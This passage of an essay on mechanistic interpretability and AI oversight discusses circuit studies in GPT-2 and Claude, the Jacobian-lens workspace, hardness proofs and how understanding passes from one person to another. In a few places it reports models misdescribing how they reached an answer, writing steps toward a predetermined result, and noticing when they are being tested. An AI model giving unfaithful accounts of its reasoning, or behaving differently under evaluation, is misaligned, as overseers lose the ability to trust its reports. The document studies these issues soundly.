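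*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends these proofs as a test of both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation. Their advantage over ablation is that a proof covers every input, including those nobody thought to try. But small gaps in understanding greatly weaken what researchers can prove. Suppose ten parts of a network each differ from their description by up to 5 percent. The errors may largely cancel out, but unless the researchers can show that they do, they have to assume a total error of 50 percent. Yip and colleagues had this problem with their rectangles. The actual error was 3 to 5 percent, but the best upper bound they could prove was 48 to 70 percent, depending on the frequency.

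As with proxy models, a network can have high average accuracy and still fail on the cases an overseer cares about. With a guarantee of 95.3 percent accuracy, the network could get nearly 790,000 of its 16.8 million possible inputs wrong.

### How GPT-2 chooses a name

Nobody trained the language model GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, for one neat task. It has about 124 million parameters and learned from ordinary text. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how it completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary". They traced this to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. In outline, the circuit works in three steps:

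1. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice.
2. Other heads, called S-inhibition heads, use this to suppress "John" as an answer.
3. Name-mover heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the end of the sentence.

Anyone who understands these steps can answer some what-if questions. If Mary gives the drink, the model should favour "John". If a third person called Sam gives it, no name occurs twice, so this circuit provides no basis for choosing between John and Mary.

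Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by three criteria. It should perform the task without the rest of the model (faithfulness), include every part that helps (completeness) and contain no part that doesn't (minimality). To test faithfulness, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences about other people. The circuit alone preserved 87 percent of the usual gap between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John".

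They also found heads that do little in normal conditions but start copying names when someone disables the usual name-movers. An engineer who switched off one name-mover and saw almost no change might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it. A person has to know about these backup heads to predict what a failure will do.

The 87 percent figure is less reliable than it looks. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that such scores can change a great deal with small changes in how researchers carry out the ablation. Suppose a head's output is always between 4 and 6, and later parts of the model rely on its being around 5. Replacing the output with its average removes only the variation, but replacing it with zero also removes the 5, and the later parts may then fail for a reason unrelated to names. Miller and colleagues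 conclude that a faithfulness score depends on the researchers' choices as well as the circuit. The score can still be informative if the researchers say exactly what they removed and what they replaced it with.

The circuit also explains the model's successes better than its mistakes. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of the same model on the same task, found that GPT-2 small gives the right name only 79.7 percent of the time. An overseer would most want to know which sentences the model gets wrong and why.

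### Tracing single answers in Claude

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers applied a new method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model the company had released in October 2024. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method. The researchers first build a *replacement model*, in which new components imitate the original model's layers of neurons but use features that are easier to interpret. They run this model on one prompt and trace which features influenced which others. This produces an *attribution graph*, a map of nodes and arrows for that prompt.

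The replacement model is a proxy for Claude, so the graph may be wrong about Claude itself. The researchers therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features inside the original model. For example, when they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found features for Texas between the question and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This result would be unexpected if the model had simply memorized "Dallas" and "Austin" as a pair.

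The graph for 36 + 59 shows two paths working in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer, at around 92. The other works out only the last digit, using features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which means the sum must end in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer. Someone who knows this can predict what kind of mistake each path would cause. If the first path failed, the answer might be far too large or small but still end in 5, whereas a failure in the second would leave it roughly right but possibly with the wrong last digit.

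Yet when the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The model has presumably seen this method in many texts, but the graph shows that it used a different one. Because the school method is also correct, a user who checked the explanation would find no error in it and would still be mistaken about how the model got its answer.

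*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of the work, describes another case, in which the model settled on the number a calculation should reach and then wrote steps leading to it. The model wrote rhyming verse in a similar way, choosing the last word of a line before composing the rest. Planning ahead is harmless in a poem, but in a calculation it can make a wrong answer look well supported.

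These are some of the method's successes. The researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. A graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens. And since it covers a single prompt, it doesn't by itself show how the model will add in a different context.

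### A workspace inside a language model

The most recent of these studies, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), looks for an arrangement that many tasks might share. It draws on a theory that most of the human brain's work is automatic and people have no access to it, but a small part enters a *global workspace*, where it becomes available for speech, planning and reasoning. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, argue that language models contain something that functions in a similar way.

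Their tool is the *Jacobian lens*. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change, showing how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly. Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace*, explains that the lens measures how strongly an activity inside the model affects its later outputs, averaged over many contexts. If h is the activity and y a later output, it estimates roughly

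J = average over contexts of ∂y/∂h

The lens picks out concepts that the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it has done so. For example, if increasing some activity would usually make the model more likely to produce the word "spider" later, the lens links that activity to spiders. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of all such activities the *J-space* and report that it has all five properties they looked for in a workspace.

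The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory of the brain that the study draws on. Their invited commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), places the J-space in a band of layers in the middle of the model. They wrote it over several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers, while Anthropic was still revising the report, partly in answer to their questions. They were well informed, but they did not independently repeat the experiments. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on a model that anyone can download. It concludes that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

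The lens could be useful to an overseer because it might reveal a concept that the model is using but that hasn't appeared in its output. She could then remove the activity representing that concept to find out what the model would do without it. This approach can answer a broader kind of question than the circuit for names, which applies to only one type of sentence.

But the lens depends on averages, so it can miss activity that could matter a great deal in a particular conversation. If raising some activity makes a word 2 points more likely in half of all contexts and 2 points less likely in the other half, the average effect is zero, and the lens will not detect it. The lens also shows that a concept is available, but not how the model arrived at it. And if the comparison with the brain is right, most of the model's processing happens outside the workspace, where the lens cannot detect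 it. The steps that add 36 and 59 may well happen there too, which would fit the model's failure to describe them.

### When several circuits fit

Researchers usually stop looking once they have found a circuit that passes their tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether other circuits would have passed too. They trained networks on simple logical functions, kept the networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation, and applied the field's criteria to each one.

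In every case, more than one explanation passed the tests. Different circuits in the same network could reproduce its behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could match the network, even when the researchers tested them by intervening on the network's parts, and one algorithm could match different sets of activities in the same network.

A made-up network shows how two circuits can both pass. It has to switch on a light when two buttons are both pressed, and training has produced two neurons that can each detect this and switch on the light. One researcher deletes the second neuron and finds that the network still works, and another gets the same result by deleting the first. Each has found a circuit that is enough to do the job, but they disagree about what happens if the first neuron breaks. The light will still come on because the second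 neuron takes over, much as the spare heads do in GPT-2. The second researcher expects this, while the first expects the light to stay off.

Rival interpretations of one circuit can be a less serious problem. Suppose an inner neuron has high activity only when both of its inputs are high. It computes "and" if high activity means "true", but "or" if low activity means "true", because its output is low whenever either input is low. Two researchers who chose different descriptions would still make the same predictions about the neuron's activity, so an overseer could use either one.

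We can't be certain that large models have as many rival explanations as these small ones, because nobody can list all the candidates in a large model. Méloux and colleagues suggest one possible remedy: requiring an explanation to pass several different kinds of test. In the example of the light, disabling each neuron in turn and then both together would show that neither researcher had found the whole circuit.

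An overseer can learn something from one explanation of a network even if other good explanations exist. People can describe the subway by its lines or by its junctions, and both descriptions may correctly predict where the crowds will go. Different explanations are a problem when they disagree about a case that matters, as the two decision trees for the parole model did. An auditor who receives a circuit diagram from a developer should therefore ask what other circuits passed the same tests, and have someone try an intervention for which the circuits predict different results.

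## Whether a large model can be understood as a whole

Suppose a language model had a thousand circuits, including ones for closing quotation marks, choosing names and adding numbers, and researchers had a correct diagram of each. They might still be unable to say what the model would do with a request that involved several circuits at once, because any of the 499,500 pairs of circuits could interact. Whether anyone can understand a large model as a whole depends largely on how many of these possible interactions matter.

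### Explaining a model piece by piece

Most research on explaining AI follows what the philosophers Kästner and Crook call a divide-and-conquer strategy in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024). Engineers build a tool for each kind of question and match the tools to the users. LIME, for instance, can show a loan applicant which facts counted most in one decision. Kästner and Crook accept that such answers are useful, but argue that no collection of them reveals a model's *functional organization*, the way its parts work together to produce its behaviour. They think safety requires this knowledge. Nobody can test a model on every input, so people need another basis for predicting how it will respond to new ones.

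Kästner and Crook's example is CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with text from the internet. When someone stuck a paper label saying "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness. A tool that highlights the important parts of a picture would have marked the label but not explained why the model relied on it rather than the fruit. Researchers who studied the inside of CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Anyone who knows about these neurons can predict similar mistakes with other labels. Kästner and Crook ask what a similar weakness would mean in an airport weapons scanner.

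This is a good argument for looking inside a model, but it doesn't quite show that anyone has to understand all of it. One fact about one kind of neuron was enough to explain the mistake, and an overview would have helped mainly in deciding where to look.

Kästner and Crook recommend studying a trained network the way biologists study an organism. They borrow several strategies from the life sciences:

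- *Decomposition* breaks an ability down into simpler functions.
- *Localization* assigns each function to a part of the network.
- Experimental manipulation changes a part to see whether it does what researchers think it does.
- *Recomposition* rebuilds the ability from the explanation.

Olah and colleagues used all of these on the curve detectors in InceptionV1. They traced the detectors back through five layers and about 50,000 parameters, and found that the network combines short lines into longer lines and rough curves, then combines these into curves. To rule out the possibility that the neurons were only responding to certain curved objects in the training pictures, the researchers showed the network artificial curves with different colours and fillings, and the neurons still responded. Finally, one researcher set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, using only what the team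 had learned, and it responded to pictures much as the original did.

Kästner and Crook regard the rebuilding as a severe test, one that a wrong explanation would probably have failed. It seems more demanding than ablation, because a person can't build a working part from an explanation that leaves out an essential step. But the result was still an understanding of only one part, and the whole project covered only the early layers of an image-recognition network, which do far less than a language model.

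### Systems that nearly come apart

In 1962, Herbert Simon described a kind of complex system that people have a good chance of understanding, which he called *nearly decomposable*. Its parts form modules, and they interact strongly within a module but only weakly between modules.

One of Simon's examples was a building. Thick walls separate its rooms, thin partitions divide each room into cubicles, and no heat escapes through the outside walls. If Tᵢ is the temperature of cubicle i, then

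rate of change of Tᵢ = Σ kᵢⱼ(Tⱼ − Tᵢ)

where the sum covers all the other cubicles and kᵢⱼ measures how easily heat passes between cubicles i and j. To put some numbers in, let k be 0.25 per minute for cubicles in the same room and 0.0025 for cubicles in different rooms.

| | Room A, cubicle 1 | Room A, cubicle 2 | Room B, cubicle 1 | Room B, cubicle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 °C | 20 °C | 14 °C | 6 °C |
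| After 10 minutes | 24.3 °C | 24.3 °C | 10.7 °C | 10.7 °C |
| After 2 hours | 19.8 °C | 19.8 °C | 15.2 °C | 15.2 °C |

For the first ten minutes, a person can predict the temperatures in room A fairly well while ignoring room B. Over two hours, room B matters, but only through its average temperature, so swapping the starting temperatures of its two cubicles would make no difference to room A.

A person can therefore learn how each module works, then treat it as a single part of a much smaller map. If 100 parts all affect one another, the map has 9,900 arrows. If they form ten modules of ten, there are 900 arrows inside the modules and 90 between them, and nobody has to think about more than 90 at once.

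Simon expected this arrangement to be common in nature, because a complex thing is much more likely to arise if it can develop from simpler parts that are already stable. Neural networks don't develop this way. Training adjusts all the parameters together and doesn't require modules to stay separate.

### Whether language models have modules

The evidence about language models is mostly indirect. Their design does not isolate modules from one another, since every component can read what earlier components have added to the residual stream. Any isolation would have to come from training.

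Wang and colleagues' test of GPT-2's circuit for names happens to be close to Simon's idea. They replaced the other heads' outputs with averages, and the circuit still did most of its job. On the sentences they tested, then, the circuit depended on the other heads mainly through their averages, as room A depends on room B.

But finding one circuit that works fairly well alone doesn't show that a model divides neatly into such circuits. Two circuits may use the same neurons. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* warns that neurons and heads that respond to several unrelated features blur the boundaries of circuits. Kästner and Crook expect that researchers will often have to look for parts spread across many neurons. They think networks can be divided into parts well enough to make the effort worthwhile, but that researchers can find out to what degree only by trying.

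Language models also differ from Simon's building in that their attention heads move different amounts of information between tokens depending on the text, whereas the building's walls stay fixed. This matters to an overseer because a model could be nearly decomposable on ordinary text and much less so on a rare prompt, and averages over ordinary text would not reveal the difference.

### The case against working from the bottom up

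Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that large models are the wrong kind of system for mechanistic interpretability because they have huge numbers of parts with countless weak connections between them. Hendrycks and Hiscott compare this to the weather and the mind, since meteorologists don't predict the weather by following molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up every neuron's contribution.

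Weak connections between modules can be ignored only if their combined effect is small. Suppose a part receives one influence of size 1 from its own module and 10,000 influences of size 0.01 from elsewhere. If the small influences all push in the same direction, they add up to 100. If each is equally likely to push either way, independently of the others, their total will typically be about 1, as large as the influence from the module.

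Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that the parameters of a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a kilobyte. If an explanation that short were accurate, they suspect, engineers could have built a much smaller model in the first place. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago. A short explanation has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

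A model's size alone may not prevent people from understanding it as a whole. A telephone directory contains far more than anyone can memorize, but a person can learn in a minute how it works. A language model may likewise use a few mechanisms to store and retrieve an enormous number of facts, and an overseer could understand the mechanisms without learning the facts. This comparison applies only to the parts of a model that resemble a directory. If a model's decision to refuse a dangerous request depends on thousands of special cases, a short account of refusal will be wrong about some of them.

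Hendrycks and Hiscott's remaining evidence is a list of disappointments:

- Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a model. Researchers found that some of these maps hardly changed when they replaced layers of the model with random numbers.
- A neuron in BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence. When researchers used a different collection of text, it responded most strongly to other kinds.
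- Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that handled one task. A slight change in the format of the task made those parts perform worse.
- Sparse autoencoders are additional networks that re-express a model's activity as a small number of features at a time. When Google DeepMind used them to detect harmful requests, they did worse than a simple baseline method.

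These failures show that many published explanations were narrower than their authors believed, but better ones may still be possible. The study of modular addition has held up much better, though the network it examined was tiny.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start with patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called *representation engineering*. Researchers look for a pattern that accompanies honesty, for example, and strengthen or suppress it. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often keep most of their behaviour after losing entire layers, and conclude that the organization of the parts matters more than any part alone. The same result could come from spare parts taking over, as the backup heads do in GPT-2.

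Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that mechanistic research need not start from the smallest parts. Biologists can treat a nerve cell's firing as one step in a larger mechanism, and can also explain it by the channels that open and close in the cell's surface. Both explanations are mechanistic. If Williams and colleagues are right, a researcher who studies large patterns of activity may also be doing mechanistic interpretability, as long as she finds out what the patterns cause. Much of the disagreement is then about which level to start with.

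### What the hardness proofs establish

Even if a model contains neat circuits, finding them might take too long. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied this mathematically. In one of their problems, a researcher has a network M, an input x and a number u, and wants a circuit C of at most u neurons for which

C(x) = M(x)

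The circuit must give the network's answer with all the other neurons switched off. The most obvious way to find it is to try every combination of neurons. A network of 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years.

Adolfi and colleagues prove that many versions of this problem are *NP-hard*, so a method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve a large family of other problems, including many in scheduling and route planning. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe there is none. Using networks with fewer layers doesn't remove the difficulty. If the usual beliefs about such problems are correct, then for many of them no quick method can even guarantee an answer close to the best one.

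An overseer would prefer a circuit that matches the network on every input, not just one. That is even harder. A researcher can check a given circuit on one input by running it once, but a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, too many to check one by one.

The proofs concern the worst case, so they rule out a method that is quick for every possible network. They do not show that the networks people actually train are among the difficult ones. Delivery companies, for example, plan good routes even though finding the shortest route is NP-hard in general. Adolfi and colleagues reply that researchers know too little about trained networks to assume that they are easy. They also say that existing methods often disagree with one another or find circuits that don't match the model, which suggests that the search is hard in practice too. Their proofs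 cover networks made only of layers of neurons, but transformers also contain such layers, so adding attention heads is unlikely to make the search easier.

People can also understand a mechanism without the smallest possible diagram of it. Adolfi and colleagues identify easier goals, such as a *quasi-minimal* circuit. A researcher can find one by switching off neurons one at a time until the answer changes, then switching the last one back on. With 100 neurons, this takes at most 100 runs. The remaining circuit gives the original answer and contains at least one neuron necessary for it, but it may also contain many that contribute nothing.

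Oh takes the results to rule out strong guarantees of accuracy except in highly restricted cases, which seems about right. A scientist studying how a model works can accept a method that usually succeeds, but a regulator may want proof that a circuit diagram leaves nothing out, and the theorems show that such proof takes a lot of computation. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers an automated search with provable guarantees, but users have to choose between more computing time and a larger circuit.

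### The case for trying to understand everything

The best-known appeal for more of this research is "The Urgency of Interpretability", a 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He hopes for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. He also mentions problems with opacity that have little to do with accidents. For example, AI models can predict patterns in DNA and proteins without helping biologists understand those patterns.

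Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that an MRI scan shows which areas of the brain are active but can't trace a thought from neuron to neuron. The comparison does support a weaker claim than it seems to, because a doctor can find a tumour on a scan without understanding how the brain works. A good scan for AI might likewise detect many faults while leaving most of the model unexplained.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network that answers new questions well already contains an explanation of its behaviour, in the steps it goes through to reach an answer. They reason that a network that has only memorized its training examples has no basis for answering new questions, so one that answers them well must have picked up regularities in the data, which a shorter description can capture. Researchers therefore have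 to extract the explanation rather than invent one.

This gives them a demanding standard. If xᵢ is the network's activity at layer i and sᵢ is the activity that the explanation predicts there, an *explanatorily faithful* account needs

sᵢ ≈ xᵢ

at every layer. Matching the final answers is not enough, so the Clock method would not count as a faithful account of a Pizza network.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a model might use concepts that people can't understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these *alien concepts*. They propose a *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*: given enough time and good tools, people can understand everything important to a model's behaviour (the strong form), or most of the important behaviour (the weak form). They present the principle as a conjecture and give no argument that it is true, but they think mechanistic interpretability would fail unless at least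 the weak form is true.

I find the first step of their case more convincing than the second. Regularities make a shorter description possible, but it may not be short enough. A description of DeepSeek-V4-Pro a thousand times smaller than the model would still contain 1.6 billion numbers, which would take a person about fifty years to read aloud. The strong principle could be true and still be of little use to an overseer who has to decide this month whether to release the model.

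Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the sparse models with the quotation-mark circuit, has also defended the goal of understanding networks completely. Those models are probably the best evidence for his view, because they show that developers can make a network easier to understand by changing how they train it. Kästner and Crook list this as one advantage AI researchers have over neuroscientists, along with being able to inspect every connection and run any experiment they like. But if such models remain much weaker than ordinary ones, people may end up thoroughly understanding models that nobody uses.

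### Settling for less than the whole

Some of the people who know the methods best have stopped aiming for complete understanding. Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition, now runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team. At the end of 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It now chooses problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and measures progress on test tasks that stand in for them.

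A model may notice that someone is testing it, which makes its good behaviour hard to interpret. When Anthropic's researchers studied this in a Claude Sonnet model, a simple method, adding a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity, worked better than complicated ones. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, takes this as a reason to judge methods by their results.

By July 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him, Nanda had given up hope of full reverse-engineering. Wiblin suggested in his summary that it would help to detect 90 percent of the concepts a model is using 90 percent of the time. If we read this as an 81 percent chance of detecting any one concept at a given moment, and a harmful plan involves three concepts, an overseer has a 99 percent chance of noticing at least one of them but only a 53 percent chance of noticing all three. Partial knowledge can therefore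 be quite good for raising an alarm but much worse for working out the plan. The calculation assumes the misses are independent. If the model's harmful plans use concepts the method is bad at detecting, both figures will be too high.

A reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that people can rarely say in advance what a great discovery will be good for. Newton could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world before he worked it out, and a ten-year deadline would not have helped. This is a fair defence of letting some researchers pursue complete understanding, but it gives an overseer no reason to count on their success.

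Work published since then partly supports each side. In 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported a global workspace, a claim about how a whole model is organized, which is the kind of result the ambitious side hoped for. But they found it roughly the way Hendrycks and Hiscott said researchers should proceed, using a tool that averages over many contexts instead of assembling it from finished circuits.

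Williams and colleagues question whether there is one correct description of a whole model. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders often see a feature split into several narrower ones when they change the settings. Many treat this as a sign that they haven't yet found the true features. Williams and colleagues think there may be no uniquely true set, and that researchers should choose between descriptions according to whether they want to control a model's outputs, detect deception or understand how it handles new cases. On this view, understanding a model as a whole would mean having several descriptions and knowing which to use for a particular question. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that nobody yet knows whether circuits made of features have as many competing alternatives as circuits made of heads and neurons.

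### Looking at behaviour first

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) think that researchers often look inside a model before they know what they are trying to explain. In their example from neuroscience, some fish find their way in the dark by producing a weak electric field, and when two of them meet, each adjusts its field to avoid disturbing the other's. Scientists mapped this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They didn't realize until they watched the fish hunt that broad signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce narrow ones. When they tried narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

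Researchers who test a language model's circuits only on short, tidy sentences could miss a mechanism in the same way. Friedman and Duede suggest varying the model's training and standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools the model can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it has available. Their main concern is claims that a model has beliefs, desires or intentions. In one study they discuss, a detector was trained to identify true statements from a model's internal activity. It failed on sentences containing "not", so it had not found a general representation of truth.

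The fish example is compatible with the CLIP example, and with Kästner and Crook's view that people need to look inside because testing behaviour is not enough. The scientists needed to watch hunting to know which signals to try, and once they had found the filter, they understood more about hunting than they could have learned by watching alone. Williams and colleagues similarly recommend studying unusual cases and breakdowns for clues to the mechanism. So the range of situations in which somebody has tested a map of a model limits how far an overseer can rely on it.

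### Whether understanding carries over to the next model

Developers replace their models often, so an explanation that took months to find may describe a model that is no longer in use. Kästner and Crook are still fairly optimistic that insights about one language model will apply to others, partly because developers increasingly use similar designs. They also rely on what Cao and Yamins call the *contravariance principle*. Under this principle, the harder a task is, the fewer efficient ways there are to do it, so different systems that do it well should resemble each other.

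There is some support for this principle in image recognition, where Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in several networks with different designs. The principle allows for variety on easy tasks, so it isn't contradicted by the networks that learned modular addition, some of which used the Clock algorithm, some the Pizza algorithm and many neither. But a language model's work consists of many smaller tasks, and some of them are probably easy too. Two models could be alike in their general organization and still add, or choose names, in different ways.

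An explanation of the old model can still save work on its successor, because checking a circuit is usually much quicker than finding one. If an auditor knows how the old model chose names, she can look for the same three steps in the new one and run the same ablations. If the circuit fails these checks, she learns early that the old explanation doesn't fit the new model. Kästner and Crook suggest that, where the stakes are high, it may be reasonable to require some such understanding before anyone adopts a new system. They see the resulting delay as partly a benefit, because it would give slow political institutions time to react.

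The successor can pass the old checks and still contain something new. If it keeps all thousand of the old model's circuits and adds ten more, 10,045 new pairs could interact, and the auditor's old diagrams cover none of them. A good place for her to start is whatever the new model can do that the old one could not.

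## Understanding through the explanations of other people and of machines

Few overseers will ever run an ablation. A doctor, a regulator or a company director learns how a model works from people who have studied it, or from another AI model. This works well for plain facts. If a reliable friend says the next train arrives at 4:15, you know when it arrives. But hearing an account of how the subway works doesn't obviously give you Mary's grasp of it, and some philosophers think it never could.

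### Whether understanding can be passed on by telling

Myles Burnyeat, a scholar of ancient philosophy, thought that understanding consists in seeing connections. Grimm, in *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*, quotes Burnyeat's example of a pupil and a proof. A teacher can tell the pupil that certain lines prove a theorem. The pupil can believe this with good reason, and so know it, without seeing how the lines fit together. Seeing that, Burnyeat wrote, "is something one can only do for oneself". Linda Zagzebski similarly thinks a good teacher can at most recreate the conditions that produce understanding and hope that the student acquires it.

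Alison Hills has a different reason. She thinks understanding requires abilities, and hardly anyone learns to swim by listening to an explanation of swimming. Boyd, in *Testifying Understanding* (2017), lists the six abilities that she thinks a person needs in order to understand why something is so:

- following someone else's explanation of it
- explaining it in one's own words
- drawing the conclusion from the reason
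- drawing a similar conclusion from a similar reason
- giving the reason when told the conclusion
- giving a similar reason for a similar conclusion

Someone who has memorized an explanation can give the conclusion when told the reason, and the reason when told the conclusion. Similar cases are harder for them, because nobody has told them the answers.

Grimm replies that philosophers have relied too much on difficult examples, such as quantum mechanics. He was once waiting for a train at Paddington Station when a voice announced that a passenger's illness had delayed it. He says that he and everyone else on the platform then understood why the train was late. Likewise, someone who asks why you are late and hears "Traffic" understands at once.

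One could object that Grimm learned very little, since he had no idea how the illness had delayed the train. He answers that even slight understanding can be passed on, just as a mild case of flu can. He could also rule out a strike or faulty equipment.

These explanations work because the listener already has the background to understand them. "Traffic" adds one fact to the many that the listener knows about roads and cars. An explanation fails without that background, but Grimm points out that the same is true of plain facts. Most people learn nothing from the sentence "phonemes can take variant allophones". Boyd makes a similar point with baseball, where a pitcher sometimes lets a strong batter walk to first base on purpose to stop him from driving in a run. A fan can grasp the reason from a single sentence, but a newcomer would need to learn the rules first. Boyd also notes that people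 acquire beliefs from one another all the time, even though nobody can believe something on another person's behalf.

The two sides disagree only a little. Grimm still accepts that coaxing cannot guarantee that a listener will see a connection. Whether an explanation helps an overseer understand depends on how much she already knows and how many connections she has to make. Tom, who knows the rules of the sepsis alarm and the nurses' habits, may need only one remark from Ruth: "A fever alone can never set it off." A new manager who has never heard of the points would get little from the same remark.

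In each of Grimm's everyday examples, the explanation adds one arrow to a map that the listener already has. An overseer of a language model may have no map to add to. Emma Gordon observes in *Social Epistemology and the Acquisition of Understanding* that philosophers who write about testimony have concentrated almost entirely on knowledge of single facts and its justification, so they have said little about this situation. Boyd accepts that one conversation can't give anyone an understanding of all of baseball, and that telling may not be enough for very difficult subjects. But he thinks people can extend an understanding they already have, as when a pitcher who can throw one kind of curving pitch learns another from a description. So a series of briefings, each building on the last, is more likely to help an overseer understand a model than one long report.

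Even a listener who knows the vocabulary can misunderstand what a speaker means. Grimm borrows an example from Andrew Peet, in which a man tells a hungry guest that there isn't any food. He could mean that there is none in the house, none that he is willing to share, or none that she likes. A developer who tells an auditor that a loan model "doesn't use race" leaves more room for error. The statement could mean that race is not among the inputs, that the decisions would be the same if applicants' races were different, or that no other input, such as a postcode, stands in for race. The auditor may remember the sentence perfectly and still be wrong about what would happen if the model no longer received postcodes.

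### Whether it matters where a correct picture came from

A listener can also get a correct explanation by luck. In an example Kvanvig published in 2003, a reader learns from a textbook why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America. Her book is accurate, but most of the others she could have picked are full of errors, and she had no reason to choose this one. Many philosophers would say that she doesn't know what she has read, because she could easily have got it wrong, but Kvanvig thinks she still understands it.

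Duncan Pritchard agrees with Kvanvig about this kind of case but not about every kind of luck. He holds that understanding can survive what he calls *environmental luck* but not *Gettier luck*. The Comanche reader has environmental luck, because her source is good but she could easily have used a bad one. Gettier luck, named after the philosopher Edmund Gettier, is a coincidence between what a person believes and the facts. *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (Grimm, 2006) gives the example of a man called Stan who wrongly thinks he broke a vase and, to avoid the blame, makes up a story about the dog knocking it over. By chance, the dog did knock it over. Anyone who believes Stan has the right cause, but from a source that had no connection with it.

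Grimm doubts that understanding is compatible even with environmental luck. He imagines a blacksmith who heats his anvil until chestnuts explode on it and times his hammer to touch each nut as it bursts. One day he forgets to heat the anvil, and the hammer itself shatters the nut. Becky happens to walk in just then and concludes that the blow broke it. She is right, but if she watched a hundred more, she would draw the same conclusion and be wrong nearly every time. Grimm thinks she doesn't understand why the nut broke, even in the first case.

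Suppose an auditor wants to know how a hiring model treats gaps in people's work histories. Five companies sell software that explains such models, but only one product is accurate. If she happens to buy that one, it is a case of environmental luck. It is a case of Gettier luck if the software she buys analysed last year's model by mistake, and the new model happens to treat gaps in the same way. In both cases she has the same correct picture and can answer the same what-if questions today.

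If she bought the accurate product and keeps using it, the answer to her next question will probably be right too. If the software is analysing the wrong model, its next answer will have no connection to the model she oversees. This gives an overseer a practical reason to distinguish the two cases as Pritchard does, but only if she keeps using the accurate product. If she picks one of the five products at random for each new question, she is in Becky's position and will use the accurate one only a fifth of the time.

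An unreliable explainer is even less likely to be right about a whole system than about a single fact. Suppose an explainer maps a system with five connections and has a 95 percent chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. The whole map will be right 77 percent of the time. If the chance for each connection is 60 percent, the whole map will be right only 8 percent of the time, and an overseer cannot tell a correct map from an incorrect one just by reading it.

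She can find out by testing it. If she lengthens the gap in a range of real applications and the scores move as the map predicts, her confidence no longer rests only on the explainer, and the explainer's unreliability matters much less, at least for the connections she has tested. Stan's listener could have run a similar test by looking for paw prints.

Finnur Dellsén has argued that understanding is also harder to lose than knowledge. In an example reported by Grimm, a person correctly grasps how a car engine works and then hears, misleadingly, that the person who explained it to him is unreliable. Dellsén thinks he still understands the engine. Perhaps he does, but an overseer in this position may hesitate to use an explanation she no longer trusts as a reason to shut down a model. Her picture of the model needs to be well grounded as well as correct, partly because she has to act on it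 and defend her actions.

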